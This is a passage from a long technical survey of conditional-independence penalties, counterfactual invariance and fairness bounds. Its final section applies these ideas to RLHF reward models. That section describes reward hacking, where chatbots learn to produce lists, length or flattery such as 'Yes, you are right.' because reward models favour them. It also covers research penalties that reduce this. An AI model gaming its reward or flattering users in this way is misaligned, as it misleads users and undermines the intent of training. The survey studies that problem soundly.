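Pogodin and colleagues first used simulated data similar to those of Quinzan and colleagues. The network predicted a target that depends directly on Z, and the penalties conditioned on a separate variable S that affects both Z and the target.

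| Penalty | Case 1, squared error | Case 1, VCF | Case 2, squared error | Case 2, VCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.180 | 0.027 | 0.258 |
| GCM | 0.198 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.169 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| HSCIC | 0.197 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.168 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| CIRCE | 0.197 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.168 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

All three penalties removed practically all dependence on Z and reduced accuracy by almost the same amount. The reduction was large because Z is an important part of the target. The researchers scaled the data to a variance of one. If this included the target, the invariant predictors in the second case were no better than a constant prediction, which would have an error of about 1.

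The methods' results diverged as the number of dimensions grew. When Z had up to 20 dimensions, CIRCE and HSCIC performed similarly, while GCM lost more accuracy at the same level of invariance. The researchers suggest that GCM's maximum over pairs works less well in this setting. When S had many dimensions, the regression itself became harder. HSCIC grew less effective and failed completely at 20 dimensions, while GCM still worked but lost more accuracy than CIRCE.

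The next experiment used dSprites, with vertical position as Y and horizontal position as the shortcut. A random vertical shift applied to every image made the horizontal position a more precise clue to the label than the visible vertical position. In the test images, the two positions were unrelated.

In the linear version, the horizontal position was Z = Y + ξ, where ξ is noise. The residual of Z given Y is ξ, which is correlated with the horizontal position, so GCM penalises a network that uses this position. With a strong penalty, GCM and CIRCE performed about equally well on the test images, and CIRCE did better than HSCIC.

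In the nonlinear version, the recorded variable was pure noise, Z = ξ, and the shape appeared at the horizontal position Y + αξ². Since Z has a mean of zero whatever Y is, its residual is ξ itself. The covariance between this residual and the horizontal position is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\xi,\;Y+\alpha\xi^2)=\alpha\,\mathbb E[\xi^3]=0,$$

because ξ is distributed symmetrically around zero. A network that simply reads off the horizontal position would therefore have a GCM of zero in a large sample. CIRCE also uses nonlinear features of Z. If ξ is normal with variance σ², the covariance between ξ² and the horizontal position is 2ασ⁴, so CIRCE can detect the shortcut. It did best on the test images, followed by HSCIC, and GCM did poorly. GCM still helped slightly, perhaps because the network's internal features were nonlinear, but it became numerically unstable when its weight was large.

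The last task was to estimate the camera angle from photographs of 28 people's faces while ignoring the direction of the light. GCM was again unstable. CIRCE had a small advantage over HSCIC on the test photographs, so the evidence for CIRCE on real images is modest.

### Why conditional dependence is hard to measure

Shah and Peters prove that no test of conditional independence works in general when the conditioning variable is continuous. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the independence holds, it also detects dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the dependence and however large the sample. This problem does not arise when the conditioning variable has only two values, because an ordinary independence test can be run separately for each value.

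He and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong with an example in which f(X) and Z are each the thirtieth decimal digit of Y plus independent noise. The two are strongly associated and Y appears irrelevant, but they are independent given Y. Shah and Peters use a similar trick in their proof. For any dependent distribution, they construct a conditionally independent one that produces nearly identical data, by hiding information about one variable in the distant digits of the conditioning variable.

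The theorem means that a small HSCIC or CIRCE estimate cannot establish independence unless the analyst also assumes that the relationships with Y are reasonably smooth. It does not rule out training penalties, because training with a penalty doesn't require a decision to accept or reject independence.

Kernel tests also often fail on ordinary data, which such contrived cases do not explain. He et al. trace these failures to errors in the regressions that estimate the conditional mean embeddings, because these errors look like dependence. If the embeddings were known exactly, a test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate could detect any fixed dependence, given enough data.

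### How regression errors distort the penalty

A small example shows how this can affect training. Suppose Y has variance 1 and Z = Y + ξ, where ξ is independent noise with variance 0.25. The perfect predictor f = Y satisfies the conditional independence. But suppose a ridge regression slightly flattens the relationship and estimates the mean of Z as 0.9Y. With plain covariance in place of kernel features, the one-sided condition behind CIRCE gives

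$$\mathbb E\big[f\,(Z-0.9Y)\big]=0.1$$

instead of zero. Training could remove this false covariance by switching to f = 1.4Y − 0.4Z, which depends on Z. CIRCE's richer features would make an exact cancellation unlikely, but the error would in general still push training away from the invariant predictor.

A second regression helps even if it is equally inaccurate. If the mean of f given Y is also estimated as 0.9Y, the residuals are 0.1Y and 0.1Y + ξ, and their covariance is only 0.01 because the two errors multiply. Shah and Peters can therefore guarantee GCM's false-alarm rate in large samples under some technical conditions and the fairly mild requirement that the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n.

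In *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024) derive the same contrast for kernel measures. They compare CIRCE with the kernel-based conditional independence measure (KCI), which uses residuals on both sides. When independence holds, the false dependence in KCI involves the errors of both regressions. In CIRCE, the whole conditional mean of the prediction replaces one of those errors. Any useful predictor has a conditional mean that varies with Y, so CIRCE is most prone to false dependence when the predictor is good.

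Their simulations confirm the weakness for variables that depend mostly on the conditioning variable, with little noise. CIRCE needed 1,000 pairs for its regression to bring its false-alarm rate down to 5%. As the number of pairs grew, it missed real dependence about 90% of the time, while KCI missed almost none. An accurate predictor is a similar case, since its output follows Y closely and any remaining dependence on Z is small by comparison. However, CIRCE was only slightly worse than KCI on real car-insurance data in which the researchers shuffled prices to create independence.

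He et al. conclude that CIRCE is useful as a training penalty but generally makes a much worse test. A test has to distinguish a small value from zero, whereas a penalty only has to move training in roughly the right direction, and the experiments with faces and dSprites suggest that CIRCE does this.

### Reducing the error

The simplest remedy is to fit the regression on more data, which CIRCE makes relatively easy because the extra cases need only Y and Z. A hospital could use the records of patients who never had an X-ray, provided they come from the same population. Larger training batches or more passes through the data reduce sampling noise but leave the regression error unchanged. He and colleagues similarly point out that a test becomes almost certain to give a false alarm if the regression error stays fixed while the number of test cases grows. *Testing Conditional Independence via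 the Spectral Generalized Covariance Measure* (2025) proves for a related test that the bias becomes negligible in large samples, but this result is of little help when the regression has only a few hundred cases.

Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues also propose SplitKCI, which estimates the conditional mean of f(X) twice, from separate halves of the data, so that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. This reduces the bias even though each estimate uses less data. They prove that the measure remains valid even if the functions subtracted from the prediction's features are poor estimates of the conditional mean, as long as the regression for Z is accurate. A penalty could therefore subtract something simple, such as the features of the label itself, without a new regression in each batch.

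The width of the kernel on Y also matters. f(X) and Z may be positively associated for some values of Y and negatively associated for others. GCM averages over Y, so these associations can cancel. A kernel measure can detect them if its kernel on Y is narrow enough to separate these ranges of Y but wide enough to include several cases. In He and colleagues' example, the covariance varies as sin(βY), with Y standard normal. For β = 2, their formula gives a KCI value about 130 times smaller with a kernel width of 10 than with a width of 0.7.

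CIRCE uses the kernel that best predicts Z from Y, but that kernel may have the wrong width for detecting dependence. Choosing the width separately to maximise the test's power can increase false alarms. When He and colleagues trained the regressions on 200 cases, some widths produced many false alarms, and their selection method tended to favour those widths because the regression errors looked like a strong signal. With 1,000 cases, the false-alarm rate was controlled at every width.

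The original KCI test introduced an avoidable bias by using regression to predict features of the conditioning variable from that same variable, although their values were already known. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (2026) identifies this as an important cause of false alarms that still matters at small and moderate sample sizes. CIRCE avoids this because it predicts only the features of Z and multiplies by the features of Y afterwards.

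Other measures of conditional dependence can also serve as penalties. *Fairness via Independence* (2024) uses conditional distance covariance, which also applies to protected attributes with more than two groups. With any penalty, the analyst can check for dependence more carefully after training, because the predictor no longer changes. The analyst can regress its outputs on Y using all the held-out data, rather than one batch at a time, and then apply KCI or SplitKCI. This can reveal dependence that CIRCE missed, though the reliability of a low result still depends on the accuracy of both regressions.

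## Whether observed independence can guarantee counterfactual invariance, 2023 onwards

Penalties such as MMD, HSCIC and CIRCE push predictions towards an independence that can be tested in recorded data. Counterfactual invariance implies this independence, but a predictor can satisfy it without being invariant. Veitch and colleagues acknowledged this in 2021 and gave two reasons.

The first is that invariance concerns each individual review, while the signature concerns distributions. They note that if setting Z to any value gave the same distribution of predictions, the signature would hold even if individual predictions changed. This is correct for the marginal signature. The conditional signature also requires the distributions to match within each label, because opposite effects of Z on predictions for the two labels could cancel in the overall average.

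The second reason is that independence between f(X) and Z does not prove that Z has no effect on f(X). Some values of Z may never occur in the training data, or the graph may omit a common cause of Z and X. Suppose the product's price U affects both the tone of a review and its wording, and that U and Z are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. A predictor that picks up both from the text could output

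$$f(X)=U-0.5\,Z.$$

The predictor's covariance with Z is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so if the variables are jointly normal, its predictions are independent of Z. But raising Z by one unit still lowers every prediction by 0.5.

A better graph and more varied data can fix the second problem, but they leave the first untouched.

### A fair coin and four kinds of case

Fawkes and Evans work out how large the first gap can be in the smallest possible example, with a binary Z, a binary outcome and an arrow from Z to the outcome. For instance, the outcome could be a prediction of "helpful" (1) or "unhelpful" (0), and Z could be the tone, with 1 for favourable. Whatever a case's hidden background, its prediction can respond to tone in only four ways. Every causal model with this graph can therefore be described by how common each response is.

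The data give p₀ = P(f = 0 | Z = 0) and p₁ = P(f = 0 | Z = 1). The one quantity left undetermined is λ, the share of cases whose prediction would be 0 in either tone.

| Response to tone | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | λ |
| Always 1 | 1 − p₀ − p₁ + λ |
| Same as the tone | p₀ − λ |
| Opposite of the tone | p₁ − λ |

No share can be negative, so λ lies between max(0, p₀ + p₁ − 1) and min(p₀, p₁). The cases in the first two rows keep their prediction when the tone changes, and their total share is

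$$P\big(f(X(0))=f(X(1))\big)=1-p_0-p_1+2\lambda.$$

If predictions are independent of tone, then p₀ = p₁. If they are also a fair coin, both numbers are 0.5, the unchanged share is 2λ, and λ can be anything from 0 to 0.5:

| λ | Always 0 | Always 1 | Same as tone | Opposite of tone | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

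All three rows imply exactly the same data, so an analyst could not distinguish them by collecting more reviews, or by running an experiment that assigned tones at random.

The formula also shows how data can help. As λ varies, the unchanged share of predictions ranges from |1 − p₀ − p₁| to 1 − |p₀ − p₁|. By the upper limit, if the rates for the two tones differ by ten percentage points, at least 10% of predictions would change with tone. Evidence against independence is therefore evidence against invariance, provided the graph is right. The lower limit is useful when one verdict is rare. If a predictor calls 5% of reviews helpful in either tone, at most 10% of its predictions could change. That maximum is low mostly because the verdict is rare. When the verdicts are evenly split, the same independence allows any degree of invariance.

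### No set of independences is enough

Fawkes and Evans extend the example to larger models by keeping Z and the fair coin as they are and generating every other variable independently. The resulting model satisfies every independence that an analyst could require, but the unchanged share can still be anything from 0 to 1. They conclude that no set of independences bounds this share, and they prove the same for binary predictors that are functions of the input.

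The second result is that among discrete causal models that satisfy the independences, the invariant ones have measure zero. In the example, λ can take any value in an interval, but only λ = p gives invariance. The general proof expresses the unchanged share as a function of the probabilities of the hidden responses. Invariance requires a polynomial in the model's parameters to equal zero, and a polynomial that is not identically zero equals zero only on a set of measure zero.

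They use the same argument to show that in almost all discrete models, the only invariant functions are those of variables that Z does not affect. For any function that depends on an affected variable, they construct a model in which changing Z moves this variable between two values that give different outputs. The function is therefore invariant in almost no models. Since there are only finitely many such functions, the set of models in which any of them is invariant also has measure zero.

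The two measure-zero results are less damaging than they sound. Models that lack a given arrow also have measure zero among the models that allow it, and analysts often have good reason to leave an arrow out. In the experiment with artificial suffixes, for example, Veitch and colleagues knew that the coin affected no other part of the text because they had designed the procedure. A predictor that violates exact invariance in one case in a million is also good enough for most purposes. The lack of any bound is a more serious problem, because a predictor can pass every independence test and still be as far from invariance as possible.

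### The same problem with continuous scores

The paper *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argued that the two criteria in its title are basically equivalent. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gives a counterexample. A person's two potential inputs X(0) and X(1) are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and the predictor standardises the input within each group:

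$$f=\frac{X-\mu_Z}{\sigma_Z}.$$

The scores have the same normal distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. But for a person in group 0 with a score of t, the counterfactual score is normal with mean ρt and variance 1 − ρ². If t = 2, the counterfactual score is exactly 2 when ρ = 1, has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.87 when ρ = 0.5, and is exactly −2 when ρ = −1. Nobody observes both of a person's potential inputs, so the data do not determine ρ. This predictor uses Z as an input, but it doesn't need Z if the groups have the same mean and variance, so the problem also affects predictors that use only X.

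The residual method of Kusner and colleagues avoids the problem by assuming that X = αZ + e, where a single error term e stays the same whatever the value of Z. Silva compares this with a model in which each value of Z has its own error term, and points out that no experiment could distinguish the two. Kusner and colleagues observe that the shared-error model still has a testable consequence, because a predictor built from its residuals should satisfy demographic parity. A violation would refute the model, but parity would not confirm it. According to Silva, demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only when combined with strong causal assumptions.

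*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) finds the same asymmetry in a historical case. In 1973, Berkeley's graduate school had 12,763 applicants and admitted about 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women, but the gap largely disappeared within departments. The paper compares several definitions of a fair process. The counterfactual definition requires that changing an applicant's sex, with the department held fixed, would never change the result. The observational definition requires only that admission be independent of sex given the department.

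If department choice and admission have no hidden common cause, every process that is fair in the counterfactual sense is also fair in the observational sense, but some processes are fair only in the observational sense. Bhadane and colleagues prove that the two definitions nevertheless allow exactly the same data distributions, so one test of conditional independence works for both. If the test rejects independence, the process is unfair under either definition. If it does not, a fair process and an unfair one may fit the data equally well.

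### A limit from accuracy

In anti-causal data, a predictor's accuracy limits how far it can be from invariance. Z does not affect the label there, so if a change of Z reverses a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of the two predictions is wrong. The share of reversals therefore can't exceed the sum of the error rates under the two settings of Z:

$$P\big(f(X(0))\neq f(X(1))\big)\le\sum_y P(Y=y)\,(e_{0y}+e_{1y}),$$

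where e_zy is the error rate among cases with Z = z and Y = y, which the analyst can measure.

A predictor that is right 80% of the time for every combination of label and tone can reverse at most 40% of its predictions when the tone is changed. The earlier predictor that switched between two features according to tone had this accuracy and reversed 32%. At 95% accuracy, the limit falls to 10%. The limit does not contradict Fawkes and Evans, because it comes from accuracy and the causal graph rather than from an independence. It is of little use for difficult tasks, such as predicting helpful votes, where accuracy is only slightly better than chance. That task also has causal-direction data, in which tone may affect the label.

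### When independence is sufficient

Quinzan and colleagues avoid the negative results by using distributional counterfactual invariance and adding assumptions about the causal model. W is the set of observed variables that describe the case. The version of their theorem published in a journal in 2024 has four conditions:

- The analyst knows the causal graph.
- S is a valid adjustment set for the combined effect of Z and W.
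- Each variable in W other than Z has all its observed causes in Z and W, and its function is *injective* in its noise. This means that when those causes are fixed, different values of the noise always produce different values of the variable.
- The prediction is independent of Z and W together, given S.

The prediction is then distributionally invariant to Z given W. The 2023 preprint stated injectivity for a single function generating all of W, while the journal version states it separately for each variable.

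An equation with additive noise, such as X = 2Z + N, is injective, because anyone who knows X and Z can work out N. The equation for a variable that records only whether a review has more than 100 words is usually not injective, because many values of the noise give the same answer. The researchers, whose proof relies on injectivity, call it a strong assumption that essentially amounts to "being able to remove exogenous uncertainty".

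1. Take a case with Z = z and W = w. Injectivity leaves only one possible value for the noise behind each variable in W.
2. If Z is set to z′, W must therefore take one particular value w′. Setting Z to z′ has the same effect on the prediction as setting Z to z′ and W to w′ together.
3. Because S is a valid adjustment set, the distribution of this counterfactual prediction is
$$\sum_s P(f\mid z',w',s)\,P(s\mid z,w).$$
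4. By the assumed independence, the first factor equals P(f | s). Since z′ no longer appears in the formula, every setting of Z gives the same distribution.

Injectivity alone does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. In the earlier exclusive-or example with two fair coins, let X = Z ⊕ N and f(X) = X. The function for X is injective and the prediction is independent of Z, but changing Z always reverses the prediction. If W = {X}, the theorem does not apply, because the prediction depends on W. If W is empty, the theorem applies, but it guarantees only that changing Z would leave the overall distribution of predictions the same.

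A larger W strengthens the guarantee but leaves the predictor less information to use. If the inputs of a deterministic predictor all belong to Z, W and S, the fourth condition forces it to be a function of S alone. For any fixed S, Z and W determine the output, so it can be independent of them only if it is constant.

The second condition is also restrictive, because a valid adjustment set can't contain a variable on a causal path from Z or W to the prediction. Z therefore does not affect any part of S that the predictor uses. This is the 2017 recipe of predicting only from variables that Z does not affect. Such a predictor is invariant in each individual case, and proving this requires neither injectivity nor a kernel penalty. When the predictor is deterministic and W includes all its inputs other than S, the theorem therefore establishes no invariance beyond what the graph already implies.

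The theorem is more useful as a reason to expect gradual improvement as the HSCIC penalty shrinks, because the counterfactual distributions under different settings of Z converge as it approaches zero. But Quinzan and colleagues note that only a value of exactly zero implies invariance. An analyst also can't tell from convergence alone how many predictions would change with Z when HSCIC is 0.03.

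The theorem fits text data poorly. To apply it to the two graphs of Veitch and colleagues, Quinzan and colleagues must assume that Z and Y are unconfounded, but in the book and clothing review example, confounding makes a penalty necessary. They also admit that they struggled to find convincing examples in which their assumptions might hold, because one can usually imagine a plausible confounder for any missing arrow.

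The theorem is consistent with the results of Fawkes and Evans, who prove that if W is a valid adjustment set, distributional invariance given W is equivalent to independence from Z given W. But if W contains a variable that Z affects and that directly influences the prediction, all of Fawkes and Evans's negative results apply. Quinzan and colleagues avoid this case by requiring the prediction to be independent of W.

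### Replies to the objections

Quinzan and colleagues object that enforcing a consequence of invariance does not necessarily improve invariance. The best reply comes from experiments by Veitch and colleagues, in which the penalty that matched the causal graph made predictions less sensitive to swapped suffixes, which were exact counterfactuals, and to swapped adjectives in real reviews. These results show that a penalty can help, but they do not guarantee that it will help on another dataset or with untested edits.

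The table of four responses suggests why training does better than the worst case. Suppose a favourable tone can raise a prediction but never lower it, which rules out the response where the prediction is the opposite of the tone. Then λ = p₁, and if the rates for the two tones are equal, the unchanged share is 100%, so independence implies invariance. This assumption is plausible for a model that has learned to treat praise as a sign of helpfulness, but less so for a large network that can respond to tone in opposite ways in different kinds of review.

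*Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) uses a general version of this assumption, *comonotonicity*, under which a case's potential outcomes all rise and fall together. This allows the calculation of a counterfactual quantity that even unlimited data would otherwise leave undetermined. In Silva's example, comonotonicity means that ρ = 1.

Another objection, that a penalty is pointless if it can't certify invariance, does not hold for an analyst who cares about accuracy under distribution shift, because the risk guarantee does not need invariance in each case. In anti-causal data, the conditional signature alone keeps the expected loss constant when the association between Y and Z changes, as in Makar and D'Amour's result on equalised odds. This reasoning does not cover confounded causal-direction data, and it does not help an applicant who wants to know whether the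 decision would have been the same if they had been of another sex.

A third objection is that the sufficient condition assumes too much. In their preprint, Quinzan and colleagues replied that any method that guarantees invariance from observational data provably needs "comparably strong assumptions". In the journal version, they say that additional assumptions are always required. This is easier to defend, because Fawkes and Evans prove that independences are not enough but don't rank the assumptions that could be added. Comonotonicity, for example, might be easier to justify than injectivity in some applications. With either wording, the fact that other methods also need assumptions is no reason to believe that the sufficient condition's assumptions hold in a particular dataset.

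*CEPAE* (2026), a paper on counterfactuals for time series, accepts an earlier impossibility result for data with many hidden dimensions, but argues that exact answers are often unnecessary when users can tolerate small errors. This is reasonable where researchers can measure the errors, as they can with a simulator or artificial suffixes, but an analyst with only ordinary reviews can't tell whether the errors are small.

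### Bounds instead of guarantees

If the data fit many causal models, an analyst can report the range of answers that those models give. This is called *partial identification*. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, describe how to do it for the share of predictions that would change with Z:

$$\min_{C}\,P_C\big(f(X(0))\neq f(X(1))\big)\;\le\;\text{true share}\;\le\;\max_{C}\,P_C\big(f(X(0))\neq f(X(1))\big),$$

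where C ranges over all the causal models that share the assumed graph and fit the data. When the observed variables are discrete, each case has only finitely many possible responses, as in the table of four. A computer can then search over the probabilities of these responses for the smallest and largest values. For a fair coin that is independent of Z, the search would return 0 and 1. Extra assumptions narrow the range, and the analyst can see how much each one contributes.

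The paper's main experiments apply the method to ordinary fairness metrics, allowing for errors such as wrong labels and people missing from the sample. For a predictor trained to satisfy equalised odds on census income data, the upper bound on the violation reached its maximum possible value when up to 5% of the labels could be wrong and up to 5% of the population could be missing. Across 14 datasets, demographic parity was more robust than metrics that involve the outcome. Small flaws in the data can therefore leave an analyst unsure whether the independence signature itself holds, particularly when the signature is a conditional independence.

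Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, apply a Bayesian version to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They derive a causal graph from the data and background knowledge, and give the hidden causes enough possible values to represent any model with that graph. They draw 4,000 samples of the hidden probabilities and functions, given the data, and report the interval that contains 95% of the resulting effects. The table shows how much the probability of a high score would change if a female defendant had been male.

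| Female defendant's current charge and prior record | 95% interval, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Misdemeanour, at most two prior counts | +7.9 to +47.4 |
| Felony, at most two prior counts | −6.3 to +31.0 |
| Misdemeanour, more than two prior counts | −35.6 to +6.6 |
| Felony, more than two prior counts | −40.8 to −2.0 |

The first and last intervals exclude zero, which is evidence that the score is not counterfactually fair to women in those groups. The other two include zero, but they also include large effects, so they do not show that the score is fair. Some models that fit the data give effects outside these intervals, so the intervals are not worst-case bounds. They also depend on the choice of prior probabilities.

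Whether a score counts as counterfactually fair can depend more on the assumed causal graph than on the data. Rho and colleagues use a graph with no causal path from race to the COMPAS score, so the counterfactual effect of race is zero by construction. COMPAS therefore counts as counterfactually fair by race, although they also estimate a non-causal difference of 23 to 28 percentage points, which they argue should still count as unfair. If heavier policing gives some groups longer criminal records, as in an example from Kusner and colleagues, there would be a path from race through prior counts to the score, and the effect would no longer be zero by construction.

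### Information that narrows the range

More observations of the same kind do not settle the question. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) summarises recent work showing that two causal models can fit the same data but disagree about counterfactuals. To agree, they must also describe the same hidden backgrounds, apart from a compatible relabelling.

Some papers obtain the missing information from other kinds of data. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that ordinary data can determine counterfactuals when combined with data from two further environments that meet a stated condition. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) uses an *instrument*, a variable that is independent of the hidden noise and influences the outcome only through the outcome's observed causes. With a suitable instrument, counterfactuals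 can be recovered despite an unobserved confounder, provided the hidden noise and the outcome correspond one to one. It is hard to think of an instrument for the tone of a review, since anything that changes a customer's mood is likely to change other parts of the text too.

Another option is to assume that Z and the hidden background interact little. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) studies models that predict the results of physical actions, such as steering a boat through an unseen current. It proves that no amount of ordinary data can teach such a model where a particular boat would have ended up on another heading in the same current. But if the heading and the current act as separate forces, changing the heading moves the boat by nearly the same amount whatever the current. The method therefore adds the difference between the model's predictions for the two headings to the observed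 outcome. On four simulators, the resulting predictions explained 86–96% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes, compared with 38–46% without this adjustment.

The same assumption would let observed independence guarantee invariance for text predictors. If a change of tone shifted every review's score by the same amount, and S were a valid adjustment set, then independence from tone given S would mean that the shift was zero, so the predictor was invariant. In the boat example, physics justifies the assumption because the interaction is small over short periods. No comparable law applies to language, where a negation can reverse the effect of swapping an adjective, so an analyst has to measure the interaction on pairs of texts that differ in Z.

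## Reward models, and generated counterfactuals as the alternative to a penalty

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the one they prefer a higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its responses score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

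A reward model is a predictor like those in the earlier sections. X is a prompt together with a response, f(X) is the reward, and Y records whether people preferred the response to its rival. If X_w is the preferred response and X_l the rejected one, the standard *Bradley–Terry model* sets

$$P(X_w\text{ preferred to }X_l)=\sigma\big(f(X_w)-f(X_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a response whose reward is 2 points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred. Training minimises the average of −log σ(f(X_w) − f(X_l)). This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

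Length, formatting and flattery can all act as Z. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one of the two responses contained a list, annotators preferred that response 65.5% of the time. The study then used a language model to rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, and had people and models choose between the versions. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across five features, the average correlation between the feature and the choice was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

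Such a dependence does more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier. If f gives half a point for a list, reinforcement learning will train the chatbot to produce lists whether or not they help. This is *reward hacking*, a distribution shift that the training itself causes. Long or flattering responses may have been better on average in the original comparisons, but this stops being true once the chatbot can get reward through length or flattery alone.

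Some such dependences reflect real human preferences. Human judges also preferred lists, and the reward models disagreed with the majority of judges in only about 15% of the comparisons that involved them, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. An analyst who wants f to match human taste therefore has no reason to demand invariance to formatting, but one who thinks lists impress people too easily might still want it.

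### An MMD penalty on rewards

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, bring the 2021 method to reward models. They sort responses into M bins by the value of Z, such as ranges of length, and penalise differences between the distributions of rewards in every pair of bins:

$$-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(f(X_w)-f(X_l))\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid \text{bin } m),\,P(f(X)\mid \text{bin } m')\big).$$

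This is the marginal penalty. A conditional version applies it separately to the preferred and the rejected responses. Both versions need many responses per batch. For length, the researchers tried up to 30 bins with batches of 128 comparisons, which leaves eight or nine responses per bin, or about four in the conditional version. They acknowledge that independence does not guarantee invariance. They tested four biases with Llama-3 8B as the base model.

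In the flattery experiment, each prompt contained a question and the user's tentative answer. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred response with probability 80% and in front of the rejected one with probability 20%. After reinforcement learning, they drew 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional penalty.

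The theory explains this order. The researchers added the phrase according to the label, so the graph contains Y → Z and the prediction should be independent of Z given Y, as in the toy photographs of Kaur and colleagues. The marginal penalty penalizes a good predictor that ignores Z, because Z is associated with the label, as in the earlier anti-causal examples.

The measure is lenient because it does not count a prompt with 49 flattering responses out of 50. The user's tentative answer was also always correct, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a stock phrase, but not that it stops a chatbot from agreeing with users who are wrong.

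**Concepts.** The second test turned sentiment classification into a preference task. Each prompt was a review, the preferred response was its correct label ("positive" or "negative"), and the rejected response was the wrong label. The researchers filtered the reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The bias score measures how far mentioning the concept shifts predictions towards "positive" or "negative", and zero is best. The table shows the absolute bias score and the accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, both averaged over three concepts per dataset.

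| Dataset | Accuracy: no penalty | Marginal | Conditional | Bias: no penalty | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty left the least bias in all three datasets, but on IMDB it also reduced accuracy to near chance, and a classifier that guesses has little bias of any kind. The large gains on Yelp also call for caution, because the unpenalised model may have trained badly. It misclassified 21–41% of the Yelp reviews that did not mention the concept, while the penalised models misclassified at most 6%.

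The marginal penalty can miss f's dependence on Z in data like these, because Z is a property of the prompt, which both responses share. Suppose f gives "positive" a reward of 1 and "negative" a reward of −1 for any review that mentions food, and gives the correct label 1 and the wrong label −1 for all other reviews. Half of the rewards are 1 and half are −1 whether or not the review mentions food, so the marginal penalty is zero even though f ignores the reviewer's opinion of the food. The conditional penalty detects this, because the correct label for a complaint about food gets −1.

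**Demographics.** The researchers sorted 35,567 conversations that mention age, gender or race into 60 bins. They measured how much these attributes affected the chatbot's decisions on questions such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect was 0.121 with an ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. Most of the improvement came from questions that hinted at race and gender only through a name. On those questions, the conditional penalty increased the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264.

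In the length test, Wang and colleagues trained 60 chatbots with penalised reward models and compared them with 56 that used an ordinary reward model. Most of those 56 also used an explicit deduction for length. Their plots show better results for both penalties. With a stronger penalty, the reward model also ranked shorter responses higher. The data had no artificial association between length and preference, so this is the most realistic of the four tests and the one where the choice of graph is hardest to check.

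### When a longer answer is a better one

In Wang and colleagues' graph, length affects the response and also directly affects the preference label, because annotators favour long responses. The part of the response that length does not affect is connected to length only through the label. The label is a collider between the two, so marginal independence is the right condition for this graph. The conditional penalty's success with the stock phrase therefore doesn't carry over to annotators who actually fall for flattery. Flattery causes their preference, so conditioning on the label would create an association between flattery and substance.

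Real responses probably have common causes that the graph omits. Suppose half of the responses come from a strong language model and half from a weak one. The strong model is right 80% of the time and writes at length 75% of the time, while the weak model is right 40% of the time and writes at length 25% of the time. Length has no effect on correctness, yet 70% of the long responses are correct and only 50% of the short ones. The source of a response plays the same role as product type did in the reviews. The marginal penalty would therefore penalize a reward that depended only on correctness, unless the penalty compared only responses from the same model.

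Length can also make an answer better. A proof with all its steps is longer than one with a gap, and a reward that is invariant to length cannot use the difference if the extra length is what allowed the writer to include the missing step. Here the analyst probably chose the wrong Z. Most people want a reward model to ignore padding, but a penalty on word count treats padding and a necessary step alike. A program can easily count words, whereas recognising padding requires a judgement about content.

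### Separating the representation without naming Z

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming Z at all. Their model, CausalRM, takes the language model's internal representation h of a prompt and response and maps it to two shorter lists of numbers. The first, C, should contain whatever determines human preference. The second, S, should contain everything else, such as length and style. The reward is a linear function of C alone. Training minimises

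$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(C)+\lambda_1\mathrm{KL}(C)+\lambda_2\mathrm{KL}(S)+\lambda_3\lVert h-d(C,S)\rVert^2-\lambda_4\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(S).$$

- L_pref(C) is the usual preference loss, computed from C.
- The two KL terms limit how much information C and S can carry.
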